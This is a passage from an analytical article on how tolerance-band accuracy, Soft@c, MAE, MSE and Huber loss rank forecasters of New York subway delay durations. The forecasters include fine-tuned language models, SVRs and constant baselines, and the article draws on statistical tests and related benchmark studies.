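The order on Soft@5 is more reliable than the order on Acc@5. The gap between Qwen Instruct and Qwen Math is 0.014 on Acc@5, about one standard error if the two sets of errors were independent, and 0.026 on Soft@5, about two and a half standard errors. But Llama Instruct and Qwen Math are practically tied on Soft@5, although Llama Instruct is well ahead on Acc@5.

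These differences may come from how the language models were trained rather than from the models themselves. Qwen Instruct trained with a wider band than the others, and its reward fell linearly as the error grew. For DeepSeek distill and Qwen Math, the reward fell fastest near zero error, so their training favored exact predictions more strongly.

### Tight estimates and hour-scale reporting

Fang and colleagues recommend the trained language models for early estimates that need to be precise, and conventional regressors for coarser reporting, such as predictions that only need to be right to within an hour.

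The results support the claim about precision. All four language models beat both SVRs on Acc@5 and Acc@10, although Qwen Math's lead at 10 minutes is small. But even Llama Instruct's predictions fall outside the 5-minute band more than half the time, and 5 minutes is more than a third of the median delay.

The global mean is a weak baseline for Acc@5 because few delays last close to 43 minutes. A constant forecast of 10 minutes would have been harder to beat, since it would be within the tolerance for every delay of 5 to 15 minutes, a range that includes the medians for mechanical problems and passenger incidents. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the language models' Acc@5 comes from information in the alerts and how much from learning that most delays are short.

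The evidence that these forecasts are useful early in a disruption is indirect. The test inputs averaged about 28 tokens, or word fragments, roughly the length of one alert, so the forecasters had little information, as they would when a disruption starts. But Fang and colleagues do not compare forecasts made at different stages of the same event, so the results don't show whether the language models' advantage grows or shrinks as more alerts arrive.

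Every regressor has an advantage over the language models on MSE, but only SVR has one on MAE. Fang and colleagues tried nine other regressors on the extracted features, including random forests and linear regression, and all nine had a lower MSE but a higher MAE than every language model in the main table. The global mean has a higher Acc@60 than all four language models and both SVRs, so Acc@60 is a weak reason to choose any of them.

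The division between the two kinds of model is also less sharp than it appears in the main table, because Fang and colleagues selected those language models for their accuracy within a band. In another run, they gave Qwen Instruct a table of past durations for each type of incident. Its MAE fell by 11%, to about 34.2, and its MSE by 17%, to about 15,900. Its Acc@5 also fell, to about 0.393, but stayed above that of either SVR. This version has a lower MAE and MSE than the SVR with extracted features, and about the same accuracy at one and two hours. The word-fragment SVR still has a lower MAE and MSE than Qwen Instruct, but the gap in MAE shrinks from 7.6 minutes to 3.3. An agency that wanted both good precision and fewer huge errors might reasonably prefer this version to any language model in the main table.

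### Weaknesses in the data

The inferred durations may contain errors that affect Acc@5 and MSE differently. If the MTA posts the all-clear a few minutes after trains are running normally, a good forecast can fall outside the 5-minute band, while MSE barely changes. If the language model picks the wrong alert as the end of an event, the inferred duration can be wrong by hours or days, which affects MSE much more than Acc@5.

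The longest event in the data may be such a mistake. It is a mechanical delay recorded as lasting more than 62 hours, in a category where the median is 9 minutes. The published mean and standard deviation imply that this one event accounts for about 86% of the variance among the category's 7,548 events. A mismatched all-clear seems more likely than a mechanical problem that really lasted that long.

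Other long events may be real but planned. The alerts cover scheduled maintenance and construction as well as unexpected incidents, according to the State of New York's official description of the data, *MTA Service Alerts*. Forecasting the length of a planned closure is a different problem from forecasting the length of a medical emergency on a train, and the main results combine them. Errors in grouping the alerts are probably less of a concern, because the current data include event and update numbers that link the alerts for a single incident, according to the notes on an older archive, also titled *MTA Service Alerts*.

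Fang and colleagues began with about 50,000 events and kept 21,092 after removing duplicates and events that, according to the vote, had no alert announcing their end. The events without such an alert could be minor delays that nobody closed or long disruptions that ended gradually. If many were long, the study understates how often forecasters make very large errors.

The incident categories may have leaked information about the outcome. In one passage, Fang and colleagues say that they assigned each category from the full sequence of alerts, including the last, and that the forecasting models used these categories. In another, they describe features based only on the alerts available when the forecast was made. One of the categories is "detour cleared", which would be an odd label for a detour that had just begun. Any leak would help the category mean and the SVR with extracted features,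 but it would not help the word-fragment SVR if the tables describe that model correctly.

The study reports the size of errors but not their direction. Most of the errors over two hours are probably underestimates, since an overestimate that large requires a forecast of more than two hours. For a passenger deciding whether to wait, a two-hour underestimate is much worse than an equal overestimate, and readers cannot tell from the published scores which forecaster makes fewer such underestimates.

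All the data come from one city with an unusually large subway, and alerts elsewhere may use different wording. A study of road traffic, *Application and Evaluation of Large Language Models for Forecasting the Impact* (2025), found that language models given a few examples were about as accurate as conventional models trained on a large labelled dataset. According to the study, conventional models generally need data on at least a few hundred incidents from the region where they will be used. A transit agency without such records would have to collect its own durations before it could use the SVR that did best in New York.

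## Why do wide bands stop telling forecasters apart?

Widening the tolerance band can only add hits, so every forecaster's Acc@c rises towards 1, leaving less room for their scores to differ. A wide band can also give a high score to a forecast that uses no information about the event.

### The ceiling

These are the lowest and highest scores at each tolerance in the transit study. The last column leaves out the category mean and the global mean.

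| Band in minutes | Lowest | Highest | Gap, all eight forecasters | Gap, language models and SVRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.471 | 0.440 | 0.137 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.637 | 0.563 | 0.082 |
| 30 | 0.376 | 0.826 | 0.450 | 0.038 |
| 60 | 0.793 | 0.914 | 0.121 | 0.033 |
| 120 | 0.930 | 0.954 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The gap among all eight forecasters is widest at 10 minutes because the global mean still has almost no hits there. Among the six others, the gap shrinks each time the band widens. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so when Qwen Math scores 0.930 at 120 minutes, no other forecaster can beat it by more than 0.070.

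Forecasters with similar accuracy can still differ greatly in their proportional number of misses. At 120 minutes, Qwen Math has about one and a half times as many misses as the word-fragment SVR.

Fang and colleagues point out that Acc@c separates forecasters less well at wide tolerances, and they use Acc@5 as their main score. Bi and Bennett had the same problem when drawing error-tolerance curves. If the horizontal axis extends far enough to show a very bad model reaching 1, the good models' curves bunch together in the top left corner, where readers cannot tell them apart.

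### A constant forecast that comes first

The global mean, a constant forecast of about 43 minutes, ranks last of the eight forecasters with tolerance bands of 5, 10 and 30 minutes, and first with a band of 60 minutes.

| Band in minutes | Durations that count as hits | Acc@c | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 to 48 | 0.031 | 8th |
| 10 | 33 to 53 | 0.074 | 8th |
| 30 | 13 to 73 | 0.376 | 8th |
| 60 | 0 to 103 | 0.914 | 1st |
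| 120 | 0 to 163 | 0.947 | joint 2nd |

About half of all delays last less than 13 minutes, and a forecast of 43 minutes misses all of them when the band is 30 minutes. Once the band reaches 43 minutes, it extends down to zero, so every short delay is a hit. The score at 60 minutes is then the share of delays that last less than about 103 minutes.

A better-informed forecaster can do worse than the constant forecast at a 60-minute band. Suppose it recognises a minor mechanical problem and predicts 10 minutes. That forecast is a hit for any delay of up to 70 minutes, while the constant is a hit for any delay of up to 103. If the delay is short, both get full credit, so the informed forecaster gains nothing from being closer. If the delay lasts 90 minutes, only the constant gets credit.

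The constant leads the better of the two SVRs by only 0.013, or about 27 delays. Two regressors outside the main results have a slightly higher Acc@60 than the constant. One of them, elastic net, has the highest reported Acc@60 in the study, at about 0.918. Yet it is barely more informative than the constant, with an MAE only 3.4% lower and an Acc@5 of about 0.037.

Lenient scoring has had a similar effect on tests of language models. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Under strict matching of the answer text, accuracy ranged from 75.1% to 89.7%. When Pall also accepted any answer that another language model judged correct, the range narrowed to 94.1% to 98.0%, and the model that had ranked last under strict matching tied for first.

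### Only disagreements count

Acc@c counts each event as a hit or a miss, so an event can separate two forecasters only if one hits and the other misses. In Pall's test, 148 of the 406 questions did not separate any pair of models.

The usual test for such data uses only the disagreements. The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced it in 1947, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it over a test that compares the two overall accuracies. If r events are hits only for forecaster R, and s events are hits only for forecaster S, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is:

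χ² = (|r − s| − 1)² / (r + s)

If the two forecasters are equally good, a value above 3.84 occurs about 5% of the time. In the invented example below, R and S predict the same 200 events, and R is right in two-thirds of their disagreements at every band.

| | 1-minute band | 10-minute band | 120-minute band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hit | 1 | 90 | 192 |
| Only R hits | 6 | 40 | 4 |
| Only S hits | 3 | 20 | 2 |
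| Both miss | 190 | 50 | 2 |
| Accuracy of R | 0.035 | 0.650 | 0.980 |
| Accuracy of S | 0.020 | 0.550 | 0.970 |
| χ² | 0.44 | 6.02 | 0.17 |
| p-value | 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.68 |
| Events needed | 1,562 | 228 | 2,347 |

Only the 10-minute band gives good evidence that R is better. At 120 minutes, both forecasters hit almost everything, so their scores barely differ. A very narrow band has the same problem, because both forecasters miss almost everything at 1 minute.

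The formula is rough when there are only six or nine disagreements. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses an exact version that treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. Six tosses split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time, so the result at 120 minutes is not evidence that either forecaster is better.

The same paper shows why the number of disagreements matters so much. Each event has a value of +1 if only R hits, −1 if only S hits and 0 otherwise. The average value is the gap in accuracy, which depends on r − s. The average squared value, which determines the noise, depends on r + s. When the gap is small, it is about (r − s)/√(r + s) standard errors from zero. If R wins two-thirds of the disagreements, this ratio equals √(r + s)/3, so doubling it takes four times as many disagreements.

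The last row of the table uses a formula from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026). A test needs about 7.85 × (d − g²)/g² events to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in accuracy at the 5% level, where g is the gap and d is the share of events on which the forecasters disagree. For R and S, the test needs about ten times as many events with a 120-minute band as with a 10-minute band.

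Small gaps can remain unclear even in very large tests. Kotawala cites two language models whose accuracy differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, which fall on either side of the usual 0.05 cutoff. By Kotawala's formula, the comparison would have needed about twice as many questions. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a hypothetical example in which a test of 500 items would detect a real difference only about 25% of the time, and a test of 2,000 items nearly 80%.

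Comparing forecasters on the same events makes them easier to tell apart, because they tend to hit and miss the same ones. Across 40 pairs of language models, Kotawala found that comparing two models on the same questions typically took less than half as many questions as comparing them on separate samples. But events with a common cause, such as delays from a single storm, provide less information than the same number of unrelated events. In one top-ten ranking, the test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs, and this rose to six when Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject.

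The published transit scores give only an upper limit on how often two forecasters disagreed. At 120 minutes, Llama Instruct has about 146 misses and the word-fragment SVR about 97, so they disagree on at most 243 delays. If the delays are independent, the gap of 49 misses is at least 3.1 standard errors. The same reasoning gives at least 6.2 at 5 minutes. The study's roughly 2,100 test delays are enough to tell these two forecasters apart even at the widest band. With a tenth as many delays, the minimum would be about 2.0 standard errors at 5 minutes and 1.0 at 120.

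### Seven perfect scores

PreRun, a benchmark of computing times, shows what happens when no disagreements are left. Molakalapalli and colleagues built it to test forecasts made before a job runs. For its most controlled part, they timed 64 text-generation set-ups on one type of graphics processor. The set-ups combined two small language models with different batch sizes, input lengths, output limits and ways of choosing the next word. They started each set-up three times and timed ten runs after each start.

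They used 32 set-ups to fit the prediction methods, 16 to check them during development and 16 for the final test. They fixed all predictions before scoring them against the final test's runtimes. Of the 13 methods, seven were within a factor of two of the actual time on all 16 test set-ups:

| Method | Within a factor of two | MAE, milliseconds | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 100% | **59.9** | 5.0% |
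| LightGBM | 100% | 64.6 | **4.6%** |
| Linear regression | 100% | 80.8 | 6.0% |
| Ridge regression | 100% | 83.3 | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, five examples | 100% | 88.8 | 8.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 100% | 99.0 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no examples | 100% | 271.4 | 19.0% |

Without examples, Claude's MAE is four and a half times Random Forest's, but their factor-of-two scores are the same. The average errors of these seven methods are at most 19% of the actual time, far less than the band allows. A band of 10% either way would probably have separated some of them. Claude's median error without examples was 18%, so at most half of its forecasts would fall within that band. The other six methods had median errors below 8%, so at least half of their forecasts would.

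Random Forest and LightGBM both combine many decision trees. Random Forest has the lowest MAE because it did better on the slower of the two language models, where errors in milliseconds are larger. LightGBM has the lowest mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) because it did better on the faster one, where the same error in milliseconds is a larger percentage of the duration. Both leads could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for LightGBM's MAE minus Random Forest's runs from −18.1 to 30.0 milliseconds, and the interval for the difference in MAPE also includes zero.

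Claude with five examples had an MAE 28.9 milliseconds higher than Random Forest's, but the interval runs from −21.3 to 73.4 milliseconds, so the test does not establish which is better. Of the 21 pairs among the seven methods, the published intervals separate only six on MAE, all involving Claude without examples, and nine on MAPE. Molakalapalli and colleagues did not adjust these intervals for the number of comparisons, so some of the narrower results may be due to chance. MAE shows a large difference that the factor-of-two score misses, but 16 set-ups are too few to rank the other six methods.

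Whether a band is too wide depends on how large the errors are. On another PreRun task, predicting how long it takes to train a model with a custom program, the weakest method was within a factor of two 21% of the time, and no method exceeded 93%. The factor-of-two band could not separate the seven methods, but it separates methods reasonably well on this task because the forecasts are worse.

### Choosing the band

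The most informative band for comparing two forecasters is usually the one where their error-tolerance curves are furthest apart. It can be slightly narrower or wider than that, because a band with fewer disagreements also has less noise. Among the five published tolerances, the gap between Llama Instruct and the word-fragment SVR is widest at 5 minutes.

But anyone who chooses the band after seeing the curves tends to exaggerate the difference, because the widest gap is partly due to luck. In the ten-event example, a supporter of A could choose a 5-minute band and report a lead of 0.8, while a supporter of B could choose a 20-minute band and report a lead of 0.2.

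Cancer researchers have studied the same mistake. They often split patients into high and low groups to test whether a substance in a tumour predicts survival. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, warned against trying every dividing line and keeping the one with the lowest p-value. Doing so raises the false positive rate from 5% to around 40%, and a reported p-value of 0.002 is then equivalent to only about 0.05. In *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (2026), a study of a gene in brain tumours, the best dividing line in one group of patients gave a p-value of 0.0041, which rose to 0.094 after a correction for the search. In another group, the best dividing line made the gene look protective instead of harmful.

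The size of the bias for tolerance bands would depend on the curves and on how many bands evaluators try, but they can avoid it the same way, by choosing the band before they see any results. They can base that choice on the decision the forecast is for or on errors in earlier data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012) notes that splitting patients at the median, or at another percentile chosen in advance, does not introduce this bias.

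Evaluators who want to search for the widest gap can include the search in the test. For each event, they randomly decide whether to swap the two forecasters' errors, then find the widest gap again. They repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the original. Publishing results for several bands also helps. Fang and colleagues report five, so readers can see that Llama Instruct's lead at 5 minutes has disappeared at 30 minutes.

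### What Soft@c adds

Soft@c separates forecasters at wider bands than Acc@c does, because it gives more credit to hits with smaller errors. When the band is wider than every error, Acc@c is 1 for everyone, but Soft@c is 1 − MAE/c. In the ten-event example, A, B and C all have an Acc@100 of 1, while their Soft@100 scores are 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. Their Soft@200 scores are 0.92, 0.925 and 0.93. Doubling the band halves both the gaps between the scores and the noise, so the strength of the evidence for the ranking is unchanged.

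Reducing a measurement to two categories loses information. In an example from *Checking assumptions* (2026), a paper on health research, splitting a variable at its median weakens a study as much as discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the split moves away from the centre. Acc@c similarly discards the size of each error, but the 36% figure does not apply to forecast errors because the example concerns a variable used to explain an outcome.

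At 120 minutes, the eight transit forecasters' scores span 0.130 on Soft@c but only 0.024 on Acc@c. Most of the extra spread comes from the two averages. The global mean is 0.007 behind the word-fragment SVR on Acc@120 but 0.130 behind on Soft@120, because most of its hits are far from the actual duration. The scores of the four language models and two SVRs span only 0.023 on Soft@120, no more than on Acc@120. Soft@c averages over narrow tolerances, where the language models lead, and wide ones, where the SVRs lead, so the leads partly cancel.

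Soft@c also avoids the sudden drop at the edge of the band. The transit results may show how much that drop can matter. The category mean has an Acc@60 of 0.793 in the main results, but a second set of results in the same paper implies about 0.913. Its Soft@60 is 0.616 in both. Ridge regression has an Acc@60 of about 0.79 and almost exactly matches the category mean on the other scores.

Perhaps around 250 delays had errors of almost exactly 60 minutes, so a tiny change in the forecasts moved them all across the edge of the band. Under Soft@60, those delays would score almost zero on either side of the edge. Alternatively, one of the tables may contain a mistake. If 0.913 is correct, the eight forecasters' scores at 60 minutes span 0.046, not 0.121.

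Soft@c, like Acc@c, gives the same score to every error outside the band. If all of Llama Instruct's errors of more than two hours doubled, its MAE would rise by about 25 minutes, but its Soft@120 would stay at 0.810.

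## How do a few large errors decide the result under MSE?

MSE squares each error, so one error of 600 minutes adds as much to it as 14,400 errors of 5 minutes. Under MAE, the same error adds only as much as 120 of the 5-minute errors. A forecaster's MSE can therefore depend almost entirely on a few badly misjudged events.

### Misses of more than two hours

The published transit scores are enough to show how concentrated MSE is. Llama Instruct's predictions were within 5 minutes for 47.1% of delays. The squared error on each of those delays is at most 25, so together they add at most 0.471 × 25, or about 12, to its MSE. The same calculation for the other bands gives an upper limit for all errors of up to two hours:

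| Error in minutes | Share of delays | Largest possible squared error | Most they can add to MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 47.1% | 25 | 12 |
| 5 to 10 | 13.0% | 100 | 13 |
| 10 to 30 | 19.0% | 900 | 171 |
| 30 to 60 | 7.7% | 3,600 | 277 |
| 60 to 120 | 6.3% | 14,400 | 907 |
| Total | 93.1% | | 1,380 |

At least 92% of Llama Instruct's MSE of 19,443 comes from the 6.9% of delays that the model missed by more than two hours. For the word-fragment SVR, at least 89% comes from the 4.6% of delays that it missed by more than two hours. The true shares are higher, because few of the smaller errors are as large as their band allows.

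The predictions that gave Llama Instruct the best Acc@5 hardly affect its MSE. If every prediction within 10 minutes had been exactly right, its MSE would have fallen by at most 25. Errors of up to two hours add between 318 and 1,380 to Llama Instruct's MSE and between 306 and 1,357 to the SVR's, depending on where they fall within each band. These errors explain at most about 1,070 of the 6,269-point gap between the two models.

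MAE is less concentrated in a few large errors than MSE is. The same 6.9% of delays make up about 64% of Llama Instruct's MAE. The table below splits each forecaster's MAE at two hours, and the part up to two hours equals 120 × (1 − Soft@120).

| Forecaster | MAE up to two hours | MAE beyond two hours | Delays missed by over two hours | MSE | Minimum share of MSE from those delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
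| Llama Instruct | 22.8 | 17.1 | 6.9% | 19,443 | 92% |
| Qwen Instruct | 21.7 | 16.8 | 6.6% | 19,110 | 93% |
| DeepSeek distill | 22.7 | 15.8 | 6.9% | 18,833 | 92% |
| Qwen Math | 23.2 | 16.8 | 7.0% | 19,638 | 92% |
| SVR, word fragments | 20.4 | 10.5 | 4.6% | 13,174 | 89% |
| SVR, extracted features | 20.4 | 15.3 | 5.5% | 17,724 | 93% |
| Category mean | 29.4 | 12.3 | 5.3% | 15,370 | 81% |
| Global mean | 36.0 | 14.6 | 5.3% | 17,631 | 84% |

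### Why the category mean does worse on MAE and better on MSE

The category mean has a higher MAE than the language models (41.7 minutes against 38 to 40) but a much lower MSE. Up to two hours, its errors add 6 to 8 minutes more to MAE than the models' errors do, but beyond two hours they add 3 to 5 minutes less. The category mean does better under MSE because MSE gives far more weight to the minutes beyond two hours, while MAE weights every minute equally.

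Predicting the mean rather than the median reduces the error on very long delays. Delays from external factors have a mean of 91 minutes and a median of 22. Suppose one forecaster always predicts 91 for them and another always predicts 22. On a ten-hour delay, the forecast of 91 is 69 minutes closer, so its absolute error is 69 lower and its squared error about 75,000 lower. On a 22-minute delay, the forecast of 91 is 69 minutes too long, so its absolute error is 69 higher and its squared error 4,761 higher. One 22-minute delay cancels the gain from the ten-hour delay under MAE, but it takes nearly 16 of them under MSE.

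*Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, expresses the difference between the scores as an identity:

MSE = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

Llama Instruct's MAE² is 1,588, and the variance of its absolute errors is 17,855. The category mean's figures are 1,741 and 13,629, so its MAE² is 153 worse but its variance is 4,226 better. MAE² makes up only 8% of Llama Instruct's MSE, so its rank on MSE depends mostly on how much its errors vary in size.

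The language models also have a higher MSE than the global mean, so their R², a common measure of how much of the variation in outcomes a model explains, is negative. R² is 1 − MSE/variance, where the variance is that of the actual delays in the test set. This variance equals the MSE of always predicting the test set's average delay. No other constant forecast has a lower MSE, so the variance is at most 17,631, the global mean's MSE. R² is therefore at most −0.07 for DeepSeek distill, −0.11 for Qwen Math and 0.25 for the word-fragment SVR.

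*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) calls comparison with simple benchmarks essential, and here it shows a weakness that we would miss from the language models' Acc@5 alone. The models may still have learned something from the alerts despite their negative R², since Llama Instruct is within 5 minutes of the actual duration 15 times as often as the global mean.

### When one event changes the order

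The ten-event example shows how much can depend on a single event. Suppose that A and C both made their largest error on the tenth event. These are the scores with and without it:

| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, ten events | 1,166 | 225 | 386 | B, C, A |
| MSE, nine events | 184 | 225 | 151 | C, A, B |
| MAE, ten events | 16 | 15 | 14 | C, B, A |
| MAE, nine events | 6.7 | 15 | 10 | A, C, B |
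| Soft@20, ten events | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.50 | A, C, B |
| Soft@20, nine events | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.56 | A, C, B |

Removing the event moves B from first to last on MSE, although B's score stays the same. The order on MAE changes too, because the three scores were close and 100 minutes is a large part of A's total. A's MSE falls by 84% and its MAE by 58%.

In the M-competition, a comparison of forecasting methods published in 1982 that used 1,001 time series, a Bayesian method had the lowest RMSE, and the statistician Arnold Zellner declared it the most accurate. Chris Chatfield then showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 had little effect (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992, *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*). *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) attributes this to scale, since series with large numbers produce large errors. Delays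 are all in minutes, so their units don't differ, but a few very long delays can still dominate the MSE.

In the transit data, the longest delays in three of the categories each lasted around 60 hours. These three delays account for about 14% of the variance among all 21,092 delays. In a test of about 2,109 delays, any one of them would add between 6,000 and 6,500 to the MSE of a forecaster that predicted 43 minutes for it. That is about as large as the gap in MSE between Llama Instruct and the word-fragment SVR. A single delay probably did not cause that gap, because the SVR also has about 49 fewer errors of more than two hours.

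### How noisy is MSE?

The MSE of predicting the global mean depends almost entirely on which delays are in the test. On the full dataset it would be about 13,500, the square of the published standard deviation of 116.1 minutes. On the test delays it was 17,631, or 31% higher. One 60-hour delay could explain the difference. Without the three longest delays, the variance of the full dataset would be about 11,600, and adding one of them to a typical test would raise the test's MSE to between 17,600 and 18,100. Several shorter delays could have the same effect.

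Noise this large would be surprising if errors were normally distributed. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, generated five sets of 100 normally distributed errors, and the RMSE of every set was within about 5% of the true value.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by √n. For MSE, the values are squared errors, so the standard error depends on the fourth power of the errors. With normally distributed errors and 2,109 events, the standard error would be about 3% of the MSE. If Llama Instruct missed one of its delays by 60 hours, the standard error of its MSE is at least 6,100 square minutes, or more than 30% of the MSE. The standard error of its MAE is about 2.9 minutes, or 7% of the MAE.

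A paired bootstrap measures the noise in a comparison without assuming that errors follow a particular distribution. It draws events at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. Each draw includes both forecasters' errors on that event. Recalculating the scores for thousands of these samples shows how often the ranking changes.

In the ten-event example, the tenth event is missing from 35% of bootstrap samples and appears at least twice in 26%. If A and C also made their second-largest errors on the same event, B has the lowest MSE in nearly three-quarters of samples, C in about a sixth and A in about a tenth. A has the lowest MSE only when the sample includes neither of the events on which it made its two largest errors. But A has the highest Acc@5 in almost every sample, because neither B nor C is ever within 5 minutes.

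Pairing the two forecasters' errors on each delay removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose they predict 20 and 40 minutes for a delay that lasts 3,600 minutes. In a test of 2,109 delays, this delay adds about 6,000 to each forecaster's MSE but only 68 to the gap between them. The noise remains large when one forecaster gets much closer to the very long delays than the other. A paired bootstrap requires both forecasters' errors on every delay, so the published transit averages are not enough to run one.

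The bootstrap can also understate the noise, because it can only draw the kinds of events that the test contains. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, tested it on statistics that compare squared errors with forecasters' stated uncertainty, using simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. With the heaviest tails, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time.

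Pernot suggests distrusting bootstrap intervals when a measure of skewness exceeds 0.8. The measure is the difference between the mean and the median, divided by the average distance from the median. It is above 0.99 for Llama Instruct's squared errors, so a bootstrap interval for the model's MSE would probably be too narrow.

Small tests are also more likely to miss the rare events. According to an article in the earth-science magazine Eos, RMSE often rises as researchers study a larger area or a longer period, because larger samples are more likely to contain outliers. A random tenth of the transit data has about a 73% chance of containing none of the three longest delays.

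Armstrong and Collopy tested how consistently different error measures rank forecasting methods from one sample to another. They ranked 11 methods on five separate groups of 18 annual series and 13 methods on five groups of quarterly series. They then calculated how strongly the rankings from different groups agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average was 0.20 for RMSE, 0.50 for MAPE and 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beat a forecast of no change.

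They estimated that RMSE would need 170 series to give evidence as strong as that last measure gave with 18 series, for forecasts one year ahead. The difference may be smaller for durations, because the series in their test varied greatly in scale.

### Costly mistakes or faulty records

The case for MSE is that the largest errors may matter most. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) recommends RMSE when large errors are dangerous failures and MAE when they are rare anomalies that should not dominate the result. In one of its tests on household electricity use, sharp spikes in consumption inflated the RMSE. A company supplying the electricity might care most about those spikes.

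Chai and Draxler argue that RMSE is usually better at revealing differences between models, because many ordinary errors can hide a few large ones in MAE. But a larger difference between scores is useful only if the noise does not grow just as much. Even when large errors do the most harm, the harm may not grow with the square of the error. Under MSE, a ten-hour error counts 100 times as much as a one-hour error, and few passengers or transit agencies would agree that it is 100 times as bad.

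*Optimal estimates for short horizon travel time prediction in urban areas* (2015) defends MAE because, although it may permit occasional large errors, it favours accurate predictions for as many users as possible.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, argues that the choice of metric should depend on how the errors are distributed. The model most likely to have produced the data is the one with the lowest MSE if the errors follow a normal distribution, and the one with the lowest MAE if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

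The transit errors fit neither a normal nor a Laplace distribution. RMSE is about 1.25 times MAE for normal errors and 1.41 times for Laplace errors, but 2.6 to 3.7 times for the eight transit forecasters. By Hodson's argument, MAE therefore suits these delays better than MSE, though it isn't ideal. The argument is about which model best explains the data, whereas a transit agency may care more about the consequences of errors.

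Large errors may also come from faulty records. If a short delay is wrongly recorded as 60 hours in a test of 2,109 delays, the mistake changes Acc@5 by at most 0.0005, but adds about 1.7 minutes to MAE and about 6,100 to MSE. It also favours whichever forecaster predicted the longest delay, even if that prediction was further from the true duration. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method of inferring end times may have introduced errors, and the mechanical delay of more than 62 hours looks like one.

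However, long durations are not always mistakes. *Dynamic and interpretable hazard-based models of traffic incident durations* (2021) describes about six incidents that slowed traffic for almost a whole day, while most lasted less than 300 minutes, and treats the six as very rare incidents rather than faulty records. *Arterial incident duration prediction using a bi-level framework of extreme gradient-tree boosting* (Mihăiță, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the longest 10% of 574 Sydney road accidents lasted between 100 and 719 minutes, and a 12-hour road closure is plausible after a serious crash.

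Many researchers remove outliers anyway. Mihăiță and colleagues did so before tuning their models, and they predicted exact durations only for accidents they expected to last less than 45 minutes. *DeeprETA* (2022), a paper on Uber's system for predicting arrival times, excludes trips of more than two hours, although it also states that extreme errors give users a bad experience. Its published scores therefore leave out, for example, any three-hour trip that the system predicted would take 40 minutes.

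Chai and Draxler think removing outliers may be justifiable when they are several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors, especially in a small sample. Hodson considers this a poor solution because it works less well the further the errors are from a normal distribution. A safer approach is to check suspicious records against another source, such as train movement data. Evaluators should remove records because of evidence about the event, not because a forecaster missed it, and should remove them for every forecaster. They can then publish the scores with and without those events.

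### Huber loss, capped errors and medians

Huber loss treats small errors like MSE and large errors like MAE. For an error e and a threshold a, the penalty is:

- ½e² if e is at most a
- ae − ½a² if e is larger than a

Taggart (2022), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted this loss for temperature forecasts. The bureau thought the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. MAE gives the opposite ranking, with 1 for the first set and 0.8 for the second. The bureau also preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because a 9°C error does little more harm to its reputation than an 8°C one. MSE gives the opposite ranking here, with 40.5 for the first pair and 40 for the second. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C matches both preferences.

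On the error-tolerance curve, Huber loss is the area between the curve and 1 with a weight that rises with the tolerance up to a and then stays constant. The choice of a can decide the winner. In the ten-event example, C wins if a is below about 13 minutes and B wins if it is higher:

| Score | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss, a = 5 | 70.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 | C |
| Huber loss, a = 20 | 243 | 112.5 | 143 | B |
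| Average error, capped at 60 minutes | 12 | 15 | 14 | A |
| Median error | 3 | 15 | 8 | A |

Huber loss reduces the influence of a faulty record but does not put an upper limit on it. With a threshold of 20 minutes, one error of 60 hours adds as much to the total loss as 359 errors of 20 minutes, compared with 180 under MAE and 32,400 under MSE. Huber loss is in squared minutes, like MSE.

Some versions penalise underestimates more than overestimates. *DeeprETA* uses one for training because being late is worse than being early. *Reliable Microservice Tail Latency Prediction via Decoupled Dual-Stream Learning and Gradient Modulation* (2025), a paper on predicting the response times of online services, does the same because missing a slowdown does more harm than slightly overestimating one.

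**Capping** the errors limits the influence of any one event. Armstrong and Collopy use Winsorizing, which replaces extreme values with a fixed limit, and they note that the limit is hard to choose. In the ten-event example, A has the lowest average error with a cap of 60 minutes, but C has the lowest with any cap above 80. With a two-hour cap, the two transit SVRs tie at 20.4 minutes and Qwen Instruct follows at 21.7. The word-fragment SVR loses its lead over the other SVR because a three-hour error and a three-day error both count as two hours. Ranking forecasters by capped error gives the same order as ranking them by Soft@c with the band edge at the cap.

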